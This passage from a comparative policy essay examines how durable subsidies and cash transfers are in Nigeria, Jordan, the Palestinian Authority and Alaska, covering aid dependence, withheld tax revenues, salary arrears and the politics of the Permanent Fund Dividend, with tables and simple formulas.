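McCulloch and colleagues found, as this argument implies, that people who thought corruption would waste the savings had 43% lower odds of supporting reform than otherwise similar people who did not doubt that the government would use the money well. If 30% of those without doubts supported a cut, about 20% of those who expected corruption would support it. Doubts about the government's competence also reduced support, but by less. Understanding how the subsidy worked made no difference, so publicity about its waste might not change many minds.

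The survey cannot prove that distrust causes opposition. McCulloch and colleagues saw no obvious way for opinions about the subsidy to affect the other answers, but someone who wants cheap petrol has a reason to say that the savings would be stolen. People who had paid more than the official price were also much more likely to support reform, which suggests that some opponents were protecting a benefit they received.

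Distrust of the government also does not explain why the two removals ended differently. Kyle and Andam (2023) observed that trust in Nigeria's government was among the lowest in Africa, yet there was almost no resistance to the 2023 removal. Distrust gave people a reason to defend the subsidy in both years, but they still needed someone to organise resistance.

A government could reduce the problem by paying people before it raises prices, as a nurse interviewed during the 2012 protests said Nigeria's should have done. Nigeria's governments have instead asked people to give up cheap petrol first and wait for the money. Atiku made the same complaint when he explained his change of position: "But now that it has been removed, where is the money?" (allAfrica's *Atiku Vows to Restore Petrol Subsidy If Elected President in 2027* (2026)).

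## Jordan and the Palestinian Authority: when foreign aid pays for bread, fuel and salaries

In Jordan and the Palestinian territories, much of the money for bread, fuel and public salaries has come from or passed through other countries, so a foreign government can cause a shortage or end one. In Nigeria, by contrast, citizens who defended cheap petrol were arguing with their own government about the country's own oil. Neither Jordan nor the Palestinian Authority relies on aid alone, however. Jordan raises most of its revenue from taxes, chiefly on sales, and Palestinians pay tax on most of what they buy and import.

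### How aid resembles oil income

A government can spend aid, like oil income, without first taxing its citizens. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik, 2017) calls aid a geopolitical rent because a country's location and alliances can attract more of it than poverty does. Over roughly a decade, the Middle East and North Africa received $43 of net aid per person, while South Asia, which has far more poor people, received $6. Jordan and Lebanon received the most in the region, at $128 per person. Jordan has long sought aid by presenting itself as an "island of stability", according to Brookings' *Fortress Jordan* (2016).

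Aid can also fall when oil prices fall. Malik notes that until 2002, aid to Muslim countries without oil closely followed the oil price, because Gulf donors gave more when they earned more.

The main difference between aid and oil revenue is that a donor can attach conditions or stop paying. Altincekic and Bearce (2014), in *Why there Should be No Political Foreign Aid Curse*, argue that aid is less constant than oil revenue, more conditional and less fungible (harder for a government to move between uses). Rulers should therefore find it harder to buy support with aid. Morrison, however, argues that the differences are few and that the harm comes from how governments use either kind of money.

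Bermeo (2015), in *Aid Is Not Oil*, offers a way to reconcile these views. Since the Cold War, aid has not generally held back democratic change as oil has, but autocracies of particular strategic importance can still use it to do so. Schneider and Cottiero (2025) studied 20 lending institutions run by autocracies and found that they lent more to authoritarian governments facing coup risks, conflict or democratic movements. These studies examine regimes rather than bread prices, but they suggest that unrest can attract money as well as drive it away. The Gulf rescue of Bahrain in 2018 fits that pattern.

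The table shows the approximate share of each budget that came from aid, excluding military and project aid that donors spend outside the budget.

| Government | Earlier | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, grants as a share of revenue | Nearly half around 1980; 22% in 2011 | 6% in 2012 | 11% in 2018 |
| Palestinian Authority, budget aid as a share of revenue and aid combined | About half in 2008 | 7% in 2021 | |
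| Palestinian Authority, budget aid as a share of cash spending | | 8% in 2023 | 25% in 2025 |

The 2021 figure comes from the World Bank's *Economic Monitoring Report to the Ad Hoc Liaison Committee* (2022), which reports that budget aid to the Authority fell from 27% of GDP in 2008 to 1.8% in 2021, when the Authority's own revenue was about 23% of GDP. The shares of cash spending are calculated from the accounts in an update by MAS (2026), a Palestinian economic research institute. The share rose between 2023 and 2025 both because aid increased and because spending fell.

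### Jordan in 1989 and 1996

Jordan has relied on foreign money since its founding. Jadaliyya recounts that British aid and a British-funded army helped establish the monarchy in the 1920s, and that landowners and merchants accepted its rule but refused to pay for it. Gulf money later paid for a larger bureaucracy, schools and a social safety net.

When Gulf aid shrank in the 1980s, Jordan's government borrowed instead of raising taxes or cutting the army, so most citizens felt the loss only years later. By 1989 it owed over $8 billion, or 225% of GDP. MERIP's *The Fiscal Politics of Rebellious Jordan* (2018) cites estimates that military spending accounted for more than half of this debt. The government turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and in April 1989 it raised the prices of fuel and other goods. Riots began in the southern town of Ma'an and spread through areas that had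 long supplied the monarchy with soldiers and officials. At least eight people died.

King Hussein replaced the prime minister and in November held the first general election since 1967, in which Islamists won 34 of the 80 seats. Over the next three years he lifted most martial law provisions and legalised political parties. The protesters did not get a general return to the old prices, and the IMF programme went ahead. They gained a parliament that could criticise the government, but the king still appointed prime ministers, and in 1993 he changed the voting system in a way that cost the Islamists seats.

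In August 1996 the government more than doubled the price of bread and offered small cash payments to compensate. Riots broke out in Karak, another southern town. This time Hussein suspended the parliamentary session, sent in the army and kept his prime minister for another seven months. The price of bread later settled at about 160 fils (0.16 dinars, or 23 US cents) a kilogram and stayed there for about two decades. As wheat prices rose, the government was again selling bread below cost.

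Moore (2005), in *The Curious Case of Oil-Exporting Jordan*, links the 1989 riots to the long interruption in outside revenue. The king may have offered elections because the interruption had left him little money to offer. By 1996 he had made peace with Israel, and the United States had written off debt and was increasing its aid. But the availability of aid is only one possible reason he responded differently in 1989 and 1996. Democratic movements were spreading around the world in 1989, and the king may have drawn a lesson from the opposition's success at the polls.

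### Fuel in 2012, bread and income tax in 2018

Jordan received about 1.2 billion dinars in grants in 2011, when Gulf rulers were anxious about the Arab uprisings, but only about 330 million in 2012. Attacks on a pipeline from Egypt had also forced its power stations to switch from cheap gas to expensive oil. In November 2012, three months after agreeing a $2 billion IMF loan, the government ended most fuel subsidies. A cylinder of household gas went from 6.5 to 10 dinars ($14), and diesel and kerosene rose by about a third.

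Households with an income below 10,000 dinars a year could claim 70 dinars a year for each of up to six members. A family of six that used two cylinders a month paid 84 dinars a year more for gas and received 420, leaving 336 towards the higher cost of heating, transport and food. Protests still lasted for several days, and some demonstrators called for the fall of King Abdullah II. The government kept the new prices. It had promised the cash only while oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and it stopped paying after oil prices fell in 2014. It did not resume the payments when fuel became more expensive again in 2017 and 2018.

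Jordan ended its general bread subsidy in January 2018, and the price of the cheapest loaves doubled to 320 fils a kilogram. Poorer and middle-income citizens could receive 27 dinars per person that year, enough to offset the increase on almost half a kilogram of bread a day. For most recipients, this more than covered the direct cost. Foreigners, including the more than 600,000 Syrian refugees registered in Jordan, paid the new price without compensation. There were only small protests, even though the payment depended on each year's budget and the subsidy had been open to anyone who bought bread.

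A dispute over income tax that spring drew much larger crowds. The government proposed to lower the income threshold for paying tax from 12,000 dinars a year to 8,000 for individuals, and from 24,000 to 16,000 for families. Professional associations and unions called a general strike, which other groups turned into days of nationwide demonstrations. Protesters also demanded lower fuel and electricity prices. Abdullah suspended a fuel price rise and dismissed the prime minister, Hani al-Mulki. The new prime minister, Omar al-Razzaz, withdrew the bill.

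Within a week of al-Mulki's departure, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised Jordan $2.5 billion. This included a central bank deposit, loan guarantees and budget support spread over several years, so Jordan could spend only a small part of it immediately. Grants to the budget rose by less than 200 million dinars ($280 million) that year. In November parliament passed a softer tax law, which set the income tax threshold from 2020 at 9,000 dinars for individuals and 18,000 for families. The protests had therefore reversed only a quarter of the proposed cut to the threshold.

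| Year | What the government did | Political result | Material result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Raised prices of fuel and other goods | New prime minister; first general election since 1967 | No general return to the old prices |
| 1996 | More than doubled the price of bread | Parliamentary session suspended | Small cash payments; the price later eased |
| 2012 | Ended most fuel subsidies | None immediately | 70 dinars per person a year until oil fell in 2014 |
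| January 2018 | Doubled the price of basic bread | None | 27 dinars per person for most citizens |
| May and June 2018 | Proposed a wider income tax and raised energy prices | New prime minister | Fuel rise suspended; softer tax law; Gulf aid |

Jordanians made their largest political gain in 1989, after a cut in benefits, rather than in 2018, when they protested against a tax bill. One would expect the reverse if taxes made people demand a say in government. The 2018 protesters asked what officials had done with public money, and many complained about corruption, but they ended up with another prime minister chosen by the king. This is closer to John Waterbury's view that taxes in the Middle East have produced revolts without a push for democracy. Professionals, who had the most to lose from the bill, also already had associations that could organise a strike.

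### Who kept their jobs

Jordan's army fared better than its subsidies. Military spending was around 30% of the budget in the 1980s, and in 1990 only Iraq employed a larger share of its workforce in the military and security services. In its programmes for Jordan, the IMF repeatedly called for a smaller civilian public sector but, according to MERIP, never for a smaller military. The armed forces added 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers between 2013 and 2018.

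Most civilian public employees kept their jobs, but new graduates found it harder to get public jobs. More Jordanians took first jobs in private firms, often on temporary contracts without social insurance. Public investment fell sharply in the 1980s and, according to MERIP, never recovered. State schools also declined.

MERIP argues that this was a deliberate strategy to protect the army and wealthy allies while the rest of society paid. The army's growth fits the argument, as does the choice of a sales tax in 1994 over heavier taxes on companies. But the civil war across Jordan's northern border after 2011 would have given any government a reason to recruit. Donors also had their own reasons to support the army. The United States used Jordanian bases and gave military aid, which made soldiers' jobs easier to protect than a bread subsidy that no donor particularly wanted.

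### The taxes Israel collects for Palestinians

The Palestinian Authority has governed parts of the West Bank since 1994, and governed Gaza until the Islamist movement Hamas took control there in 2007. The Authority does not control its borders. Under the Paris Protocol, Israel collects VAT and customs duties on goods bound for the Palestinian territories and is supposed to pass the money on every month, less a 3% fee. These clearance revenues average more than $255 million a month and make up about 68% of the Authority's public income, according to a government report described by the official news agency WAFA in *Israel's withholding of Palestinian clearance revenues cripples essential services* (2026).

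Clearance revenues are taxes, not rent, because Palestinian consumers pay them. Rawhi Fattouh, who chairs the Palestinian National Council, said in July 2026 that they were "not a grant or gift from Israel" (Xinhua's *Palestinian officials condemn Israel's latest tax revenue freeze* (2026)). But they expose the Authority's budget to the same risk as aid, because a foreign government can withhold them. Israel withheld about $500 million between 2000 and 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising. It withheld $1.1 billion in 2006 and 2007, $100 million in 2012 and $450 million in 2015, after Palestinian voters or leaders took steps it opposed.

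According to WAFA, Israel withheld about 200 million shekels a month from the Authority before the Hamas attack of October 2023, and 500 to 600 million a month after the war in Gaza began. In May 2025 it stopped all transfers. Israel says the Authority uses the money to encourage and support terrorism. The Palestinian government put the total withheld at more than $7 billion in November 2026, while the Israeli newspaper Haaretz had reported $4.6 billion in July. Four more months at $255 million a month would add only about $1 billion, so the two totals must include different things.

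Donors replaced part of the loss by raising budget support from 1.3 billion shekels in 2023 to 3.2 billion in 2025. That increase, about $550 million, was roughly a quarter of the clearance revenue due between May and December 2025. New Lines' *The West Bank on Strike* puts aid at only 1% of the budget, far below what the accounts show.

The aid was also irregular, which makes it hard for a government to promise full monthly salaries. The World Bank's *PFRD1 Review* compares equivalent periods of 2024 and 2025. Algeria gave $106 million in the first period and nothing in the second. Total donor financing was $453 million in the first nine months of 2025 and $938 million for the whole year, so more than half arrived in the last three months.

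### Three salary crises

After Hamas won the Palestinian election of January 2006, Israel stopped passing on the taxes it collected for the Palestinian Authority, and Western donors suspended direct aid to the new Hamas-led government. Public employees went months without regular pay and in 2006 received perhaps half of what they had earned. That September tens of thousands of them went on strike over unpaid salaries, a strike pictured in Al-Monitor's *Palestinian teachers strike over pay dispute* (2013). European donors set up a scheme that bypassed ministers and paid allowances directly to health workers, pensioners and poor families. Regular salaries resumed only in July 2007, after President Mahmoud Abbas dismissed the Hamas-led government. Israel and the donors then released money to its replacement, which gradually repaid the arrears.

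The 2019 crisis began in February, when Israel decided to deduct about $10 million a month from the Authority's clearance revenue, the amount it said the Authority paid to prisoners in Israeli jails and their families. The Authority refused to accept any clearance revenue unless Israel paid it in full, so in the meantime it went without far more than the year's $138 million deduction (Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Warns of Severe Shock Facing Palestinian Economy* (2019)). Most employees received 50% to 60% of their pay. The Authority began accepting the money again in October and then repaid employees. A similar refusal in 2020, over Israeli plans to annex parts of the West Bank, also ended with repayment.

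In the crisis that began in November 2021, the Authority has not repaid what it owes.

| Period | Share of salary paid |
|---|---|
| November 2021 to September 2023 | Around 80% |
| October 2023 to end of 2025 | Mostly 50% to 70% |
| January 2026 | A flat 2,000 shekels (about $670) |
| June to November 2026 | Payments of at least 50%, with a minimum of 2,000 shekels |

The Authority has protected its lowest earners throughout. Under the rule it announced in June 2026, an employee with a salary of 3,000 shekels receives 2,000 (67%), while one with a salary of 6,000 receives 3,000 (50%). The Authority also pays late. It paid July's salaries on 26 October, and on 23 November employees were still waiting for a payment towards their August salaries. Three days later the finance ministry made another payment at 50%, according to PNN's *المالية تعلن صرف رواتب الموظفين اليوم بنسبة 50%* (2026).

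### How unpaid salaries work as a cut

The Authority has not formally reduced anyone's salary. According to the World Bank's review, salaries still rise by 1.25% a year, as the civil service law requires. A salary of 5,000 shekels therefore increases by 62.5 shekels, but an employee on half pay receives only about 31 of them, and the rest is added to the arrears. In June 2026 the finance ministry promised to pay the remainder of salaries "when financial resources allow", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Palestinian Authority offers workers 50% wage several months into mass strike* (2026).

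If W is the monthly salary and s_t the share paid in month t, the government owes the employee

A = Σ (1 − s_t) W

Suppose an employee on 5,000 shekels received 80% for the 23 months to September 2023 and 60% for the next 27 months. By the end of 2025 the debt would be

(23 × 0.2 + 27 × 0.4) × 5,000 = 15.4 × 5,000 = 77,000 shekels

or more than fifteen months' pay. The official total was $2.85 billion at that date, according to the World Bank's *Economic Update on the West Bank and Gaza* (2026). With around 150,000 employees, that is an average of about $19,000 each.

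Even full repayment would not make up the loss if it came late and without interest. For an employee who had to borrow at 6% a year, 77,000 shekels repaid after five years would be worth about 57,500 in today's money (77,000 / 1.06⁵). Many employees have taken bank loans against their future salaries, so they are paying interest to replace money that their employer owes them. The World Bank puts banks' total lending to the Authority and its employees at $5.3 billion, of which $3.3 billion went directly to the Authority, so employees owe about $2 billion.

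Owing employees part of their salaries has some advantages for the Authority over an open pay cut. Employees keep their rank, their pension claims and a hope of repayment, all of which they could lose by resigning. The arrears are also excluded from the World Bank's $4.8 billion figure for the Authority's public debt, which covers only loans from local banks and foreign debt. Iran's government always made its payment in full but let inflation reduce its value, whereas the Authority records the shortfall as a debt. That gives its employees a stronger claim if money returns, as it did in 2007 and 2019.

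Poor families on social assistance have a weaker claim. The Palestinian Authority cut spending on transfers by 12% in the first nine months of 2025, mainly by reducing payments under its cash programme. The World Bank describes this as lower spending and does not count it as arrears.

Five years after the shortfall began, Palestinian public employees still have their jobs but receive about half their pay, and prices have risen. If a durable benefit is one that keeps most of its real value, their salaries have not been durable, even though the legal value of those salaries has gone up.

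### Strikes against a government without money

Palestinian teachers went on strike over pay in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to Progressive International's *How Israel's financial strangulation of the West Bank* (2026), the government broke its promises to them and transferred some strikers to other schools in retaliation. In 2022 it had promised a 15% rise when it could afford to pay only about 80% of existing salaries.

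Public doctors began a long strike in late 2025. Their union demanded "full salaries for full working hours", according to Mondoweiss' *West Bank healthcare workers go on strike* (2026). On 21 April 2026, after the flat payment of 2,000 shekels, medical unions closed hospitals across the West Bank to all but life-threatening cases. Nurses announced shorter hours in May. The June payment was more generous to higher earners. The strikes may have had some effect, but the government may simply have found more money to borrow.

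Many employees have reduced their work to match their pay. Daily Sabah (2026) reports that schools cut the week from five days to three when teachers were on 60% pay. About 630,000 pupils lost lessons. The health minister, Majed Abu Ramadan, said that unpaid staff were not coming to work and that routine surgery was being delayed (PBS News' *Rights group warns Israel's policies are pushing the West Bank healthcare system*). Shorter hours let employees save on transport or earn money elsewhere, which shifts part of their loss to pupils and patients.

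Not paying suppliers has had a similar effect. Between 2022 and 2025 the Authority financed nearly half its annual health spending by delaying payment. One patient told Mondoweiss that she used to get any medicine for 5 shekels on public insurance. Her insurance had not been abolished, but she now had to buy her own blood pressure tablets, some of which cost up to 60 shekels.

### The payments to prisoners' families

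The Authority has long paid monthly allowances to Palestinians in Israeli jails and to families of people killed by Israeli forces, including some who had attacked Israelis. Prisoners with longer sentences received more. Israeli and American officials said this rewarded violence and called it "pay for slay", while Palestinian officials called it support for families who had lost a breadwinner. A 2018 Israeli law provided for deducting the value of these payments from clearance revenue.

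In February 2025, under pressure from the United States and European donors, Abbas decreed an end to the system and moved the families to a need-based welfare programme. Three months later Israel stopped transferring any clearance revenue. In April 2026 the US State Department said payments to the families of attackers had continued, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Abbas confirmed this in May. The two sides dispute how far the Authority had changed the system. But the deductions for prisoners in 2019 were only around a twentieth of clearance revenue, so this benefit alone cannot explain why the Authority lost all of it.

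Governments were now negotiating over the families' entitlement. The families could press Abbas to keep it, and he had strong domestic reasons to agree, but keeping it could cost teachers and doctors part of their salaries.

### Whom citizens can bargain with

Jordanians who wanted cheaper bread or lower taxes could only put pressure on their king, but his foreign allies feared he might lose his throne. The protesters' interests overlapped with those of the allies enough that protests in 2018 made the allies more willing to send aid. The protesters had no say over the terms, however, and the aid gave the king a way to ease discontent without sharing power.

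Palestinian public employees have much less influence over whoever controls their pay. A strike in Ramallah costs Israel's treasury nothing. Some Israeli officials may fear disorder in the West Bank, which is one reason Israel has released money in the past. But the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, who decides on the transfers, publicly pledged in September 2025 to bring about the Authority's collapse, so the threat of collapse would not persuade him to release the money.

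Donors are more responsive, but they choose whom to help. Japan gave $10 million towards salaries in education and health, which make up about 60% of the wage bill. The European scheme of 2006 also favoured health workers. Funding the salaries of clerks and police officers appeals less to foreign taxpayers, and Palestinians cannot vote out European ministers who reduce the grant.

Palestinians have had no national parliamentary election since 2006, so they have little formal control over their own government either. An election would make the government more accountable for how it shared out the available money, but would not give it control of the taxes. The 2006 election left it with less control over its revenue, because Israel and the donors cut off funds in response to the result.

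Israel was withholding taxes that Palestinians had already paid. In December 2026 the Authority responded to reports that Israel might give some of this revenue to the Board of Peace, the international body set up to oversee Gaza's reconstruction. It insisted that nobody could transfer the money without its consent (WAFA's *Statement by the Palestinian Government on withheld clearance revenues* (2026)).

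## Alaska: an oil dividend cut in a democracy without an income tax

Alaskans elect the governor and legislature who decide how much of the state's oil wealth they receive, whereas Palestinian teachers cannot vote out the Israeli minister who withholds their government's taxes. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend each year from its oil savings. Some proposals for AI-funded transfers copy this arrangement. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend, and ten years later residents got little more than a quarter of what the formula in state law would have given them.

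### How Alaska set up the fund and the dividend

In 1976, a year before oil began to flow from Prudhoe Bay on the north coast, voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Alaska Permanent Fund. Governor Jay Hammond had proposed it to save some of the oil money for later generations and to stop politicians from wasting it. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income must go into the fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. Changing that rule would take another amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

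The amendment does not mention a dividend and left the fund's investment income to the legislature, which decided in 1980 to share some of it with residents. The first plan set larger payments for longer-term residents, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for discriminating against newcomers. The state then paid each eligible resident $1,000. Children qualify, and most people can apply once they have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year.

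The dividend formula is in an ordinary law, which the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* explains in three steps. The fund's managers add up its net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total. Half of that goes to dividends, and officials divide it by the number of eligible residents. For each person,

D = 0.5 × 0.21 × (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ + I₅) / N

where I is the net income in each year and N is the number of recipients. Residents as a group therefore get slightly more than half of an average year's income. The five-year total smooths out most swings in the markets, but one very bad year lowers five dividends in a row. After the financial crisis the dividend fell to $900 in 2013, then more than doubled to $1,884 in 2014, when the worst year dropped out of the total.

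Legislators also repealed the state income tax in 1980, because oil was bringing in more than the state needed. Alaska is now the only American state with no broad statewide tax. Its taxes fall mainly on oil and other resources, and on a few goods such as motor fuel, alcohol and tobacco.

In 1999, after oil had fallen to around $10 a barrel, the state asked voters in an advisory ballot whether it should use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% said no, and politicians went on paying the full dividend for another 16 years.

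### The 2016 veto

Oil prices fell by more than half in the second half of 2014. Alaska's deficits averaged nearly $3 billion a year between fiscal years 2014 and 2018, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, an analysis by the legislature's non-partisan staff. The state had almost $16 billion in budget reserves, separate from the Permanent Fund, and by 2020 it had spent all but $2 billion.

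Governor Bill Walker, an independent, proposed an income tax and a new way of using the fund's earnings, but the legislature passed neither in 2016. That May it approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Walker used his line-item veto to reduce the sum to $695.65 million. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,000.

Overriding the veto would have required votes from three-quarters of the 60 legislators. They met in July but did not vote on an override. The veto did not reduce that year's deficit, because the $666 million it saved stayed in the fund. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto "by far" the hardest decision he had made as governor and said it was necessary for dividends to continue.

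### Why the court let the veto stand

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued the state. They argued that the formula transferred the money automatically, so the governor had no budget item to veto.

Alaska's constitution generally forbids dedicating state revenue to a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to weigh all needs against each other every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund, and its last sentence provides that the fund's income shall go into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs read this as allowing the legislature to dedicate the income to dividends by law, as it had done.

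The court disagreed in August 2017. It held that the exception covers the oil money going into the fund but not the income the fund earns. The words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature keep that income in a separate account, but not commit it in advance. The judges found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to allow such a commitment, and thought so large a change would have caused some public debate. The legislature had approved the dividend transfer every year since 1982, apparently in case the constitution required it.

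The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The governor can also veto all or part of it, even though the formula is worded as mandatory. The court had earlier allowed another governor to veto a cash bonus for older residents that a law required the state to pay.

The plaintiffs complained that both the governor and the legislature could now ignore a law still in force, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The legislature did so in 2017, when it set the dividend at $1,100, well below the formula amount, and it has not followed the formula since.

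### The 2018 rule and what it left open

In 2018 the legislature passed a law that allowed regular use of the fund's earnings for government, which voters had rejected in 1999. Each year the state may draw 5% of the fund's average market value over five earlier years (5.25% for the first three years):

draw = 0.05 × (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄ + V₅) / 5

where V is the fund's value at the end of each year. The limit depends on the size of the fund and not on the price of oil or the state's need for money. Deficits fell to an average of about $250 million a year between 2019 and 2025, and temporary federal pandemic aid covered some of them.

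The law did not settle how to divide the draw between dividends and government spending, and it left the old dividend formula in force. The table shows the choice for fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026 and includes the dividend paid that October. The cost of the $1,000 dividend is approximate.

| Fiscal year 2027 | Old formula | What the legislature chose |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the fund | $3,997 million | $3,997 million |
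| Cost of dividends | $2,366 million | about $680 million |
| Share of the draw paid as dividends | 59% | 17% |
| Dividend per person | about $3,700 | $1,000 |
| Left for government | $1,631 million | about $3,317 million |

Under the autumn 2025 revenue forecast, a $1,000 dividend would have left the state with a surplus of $150 million, while the full formula would have left a deficit of $1.53 billion, according to budget office figures published by the Alaska Legislature. The difference of almost $1.7 billion is more than Alaska's general fund budget for education.

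### A protected fund and an unprotected payment

The Permanent Fund grew from about $53 billion in mid-2016 to $91.9 billion in mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). After inflation, it grew by roughly a quarter. The constitution has protected the fund well, at least compared with Kuwait's Future Generations Fund, which the government gave itself access to by decree. But a growing fund does not guarantee a growing dividend, because legislators can spend the increase on something else.

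Even the principal has no guaranteed protection against inflation. Investment income goes into an account called the earnings reserve, which pays for both dividends and government. Legislators have usually moved some of this money into the principal each year to offset inflation, but they are free not to. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that they skipped the transfer for a second year in 2026. At 2.5% inflation, the principal of about $59 billion loses nearly $1.5 billion in buying power a year.

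The earnings reserve can also run out while the principal remains intact, and then the state could pay neither dividends nor the government's share of the draw. In January 2026 the Legislative Finance Division projected that if the state followed all its spending formulas, including the one for dividends, and raised no new revenue, the main budget reserve would run out by 2028. If the state then covered its deficits from the earnings reserve, that reserve would be empty by 2033. The projection supports Walker's claim that full dividends could not continue on existing revenue, though a tax could have closed the same gap.

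### Efforts to restore the dividend

Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, became governor in 2018 after promising full dividends and back payments for the years when dividends had been cut. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including about $130 million for the state university. Protests and a campaign to recall him followed. He reversed part of the cuts, and that year's dividend was $1,606, a little over half the formula amount. Many voters who wanted a full dividend evidently opposed cutting the university's budget to fund it.

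Dunleavy also proposed a constitutional amendment that would guarantee half of each year's draw for dividends. This would have provided about $2 billion in fiscal year 2027, nearly three times what the legislature chose, but legislators did not send it to voters. Wielechowski had called for constitutional protection after losing in court (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017). Some supporters of the dividend then hoped to bypass the legislature through a constitutional convention. About 70% of voters rejected one in 2022, but the vote was a poor test of support for the dividend because a convention could have rewritten any part of the constitution.

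High oil prices helped recipients more that year than any of these efforts. The Senate wanted to pay each resident $5,500, but the House objected that this would take too much from savings, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature meets deadline, passing budget and some bills that resemble 'turduckens'* (2022). They settled on about $3,200, and residents received $3,284 shortly before Dunleavy won re-election.

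The table shows payments in selected years and their value in 2014 dollars, calculated from US consumer prices. The last figure is an estimate.

| Year | Payment | In 2014 dollars | How politicians set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $900 | $910 | Full formula |
| 2014 | $1,884 | $1,884 | Full formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,070 | Full formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $1,010 | Governor's veto |
| 2019 | $1,606 | $1,490 | Yearly budget |
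| 2020 | $992 | $910 | Yearly budget |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $2,660 | Yearly budget, with energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $740 | Yearly budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $850 | Yearly budget, with energy relief |

Whether the dividend was durable depends on the baseline year. Compared with the 2014 payment, it kept more than half of its real value in each of the next five years, so it narrowly counts as durable, but compared with the 2015 payment, it fell below half immediately. The 2025 dividend was worth less after inflation than any before it, according to *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* (Sorrell, 2025).

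### The 2026 budget

For the seventh year in a row, Dunleavy proposed a budget with a deficit. It included the full formula dividend and would have taken $1.5 billion from the main budget reserve, almost half of the remaining balance. A House draft budget had no dividend until members amended it to pay the full formula amount, the Juneau Independent reports. Neither version was likely to survive. The Senate voted 17 to 3 for a $1,000 dividend plus a $150 energy rebate, according to Brooks (2026).

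The war with Iran had meanwhile raised the price of Alaska's oil. Between autumn and April, the forecast of state revenue for fiscal year 2026, excluding the fund draw, rose by about $545 million to the $2,693 million given in the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor’s Amended Budget* (2026). Legislators used some of this for a one-off energy payment of $200 per person, which brought the total payment to $1,200. They also set aside up to $144 million for schools, depending on the oil price, according to KTOO's *Lawmakers land on $1,200 payout, as they negotiate AKLNG bill*. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that payments to nearly 600,000 people began on 1 October. The energy payments therefore cost about $120 million, less than the maximum set aside for schools.

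The Legislative Finance Division describes the dividend as a "shock absorber". In most recent years the governor has proposed a full dividend, and the legislature has reduced it and spent more on other things. The dividend then rises and falls with the price of oil, even though it is supposedly paid from the fund's earnings on investments around the world.

Legislators have had even less success with taxes. The House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate rejected it by 15 votes to 4. In 2025 Dunleavy vetoed a corporate tax change aimed at digital businesses that would have raised only $25 million to $65 million a year. In July 2026 negotiators added a wider corporate tax to a bill that cut taxes on a planned gas pipeline. They sent the bill to a final vote without knowing whether both houses and the governor would accept it (Stone, 2026, *Committee sets Alaska LNG tax cut bill, including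 expanded corporate tax*).

### Who loses more from a dividend cut than from a tax

A dividend cut takes the same amount from every recipient regardless of income, so larger families lose more. In 2016, economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage compared ways of closing the state's deficit. They found that a smaller dividend would take the largest share of income from poor households, while an income tax would fall more heavily on the well-off.

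Based on the Legislative Finance Division's estimates, a 3% income tax without exemptions might raise up to $1,011 million a year. The state would have to cut each of 600,000 dividends by roughly $1,700 to save the same amount.

| Household | Income tax of 3% | Dividend cut of $1,700 each |
|---|---|---|
| Couple with two children, income $40,000 | $1,200 | $6,800 |
| Couple with two children, income $100,000 | $3,000 | $6,800 |
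| Couple with two children, income $300,000 | $9,000 | $6,800 |
| One adult, income $30,000 | $900 | $1,700 |
| One adult, income $150,000 | $4,500 | $1,700 |

The family on $40,000 loses 17% of its income from the dividend cut and 3% from the tax. A family of four earning less than about $227,000 would lose less from the tax than from the cut, as would a single adult earning less than about $57,000. The cut's burden is probably even more uneven than these figures suggest, because residents owe federal income tax on the dividend and those in high tax brackets would have kept less of it. An income tax could also apply to the many people who work in Alaska's oil fields and fisheries but live in other states and receive no dividend.

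A sales tax would be harder on poor households than an income tax, but visitors would pay part of it. At 4% with few exemptions, it might raise up to $1.83 billion, enough to pay the full formula dividend in fiscal year 2027. Using the tax to fund dividends would help low-spending families with children and hurt people who spend a lot.

Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, makes a related argument that the dividend gives property income to Alaskans who own little property. In 2024 the richest fifth of American households received an average of about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, while the middle fifth received about $1,300. Keithley has long campaigned for larger dividends, but the point about who loses most from a cut does not depend on his politics.

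### Why voters did not keep the full amount

By these figures, most Alaskans would do better with an income tax than with a dividend cut of the same size, yet their representatives chose the cut, partly for procedural reasons. Kuwait's assembly could protect cheap electricity by refusing to pass a law, because the old price stayed in force. Alaska's dividend, like the Saudi cash transfer, needs a new decision every year, so if politicians cannot agree, there is no dividend. Governors can also use the veto to cut the dividend but not to raise it, so Walker could halve it on his own, while Dunleavy, who wanted a larger one, could not add to what the legislature approved.

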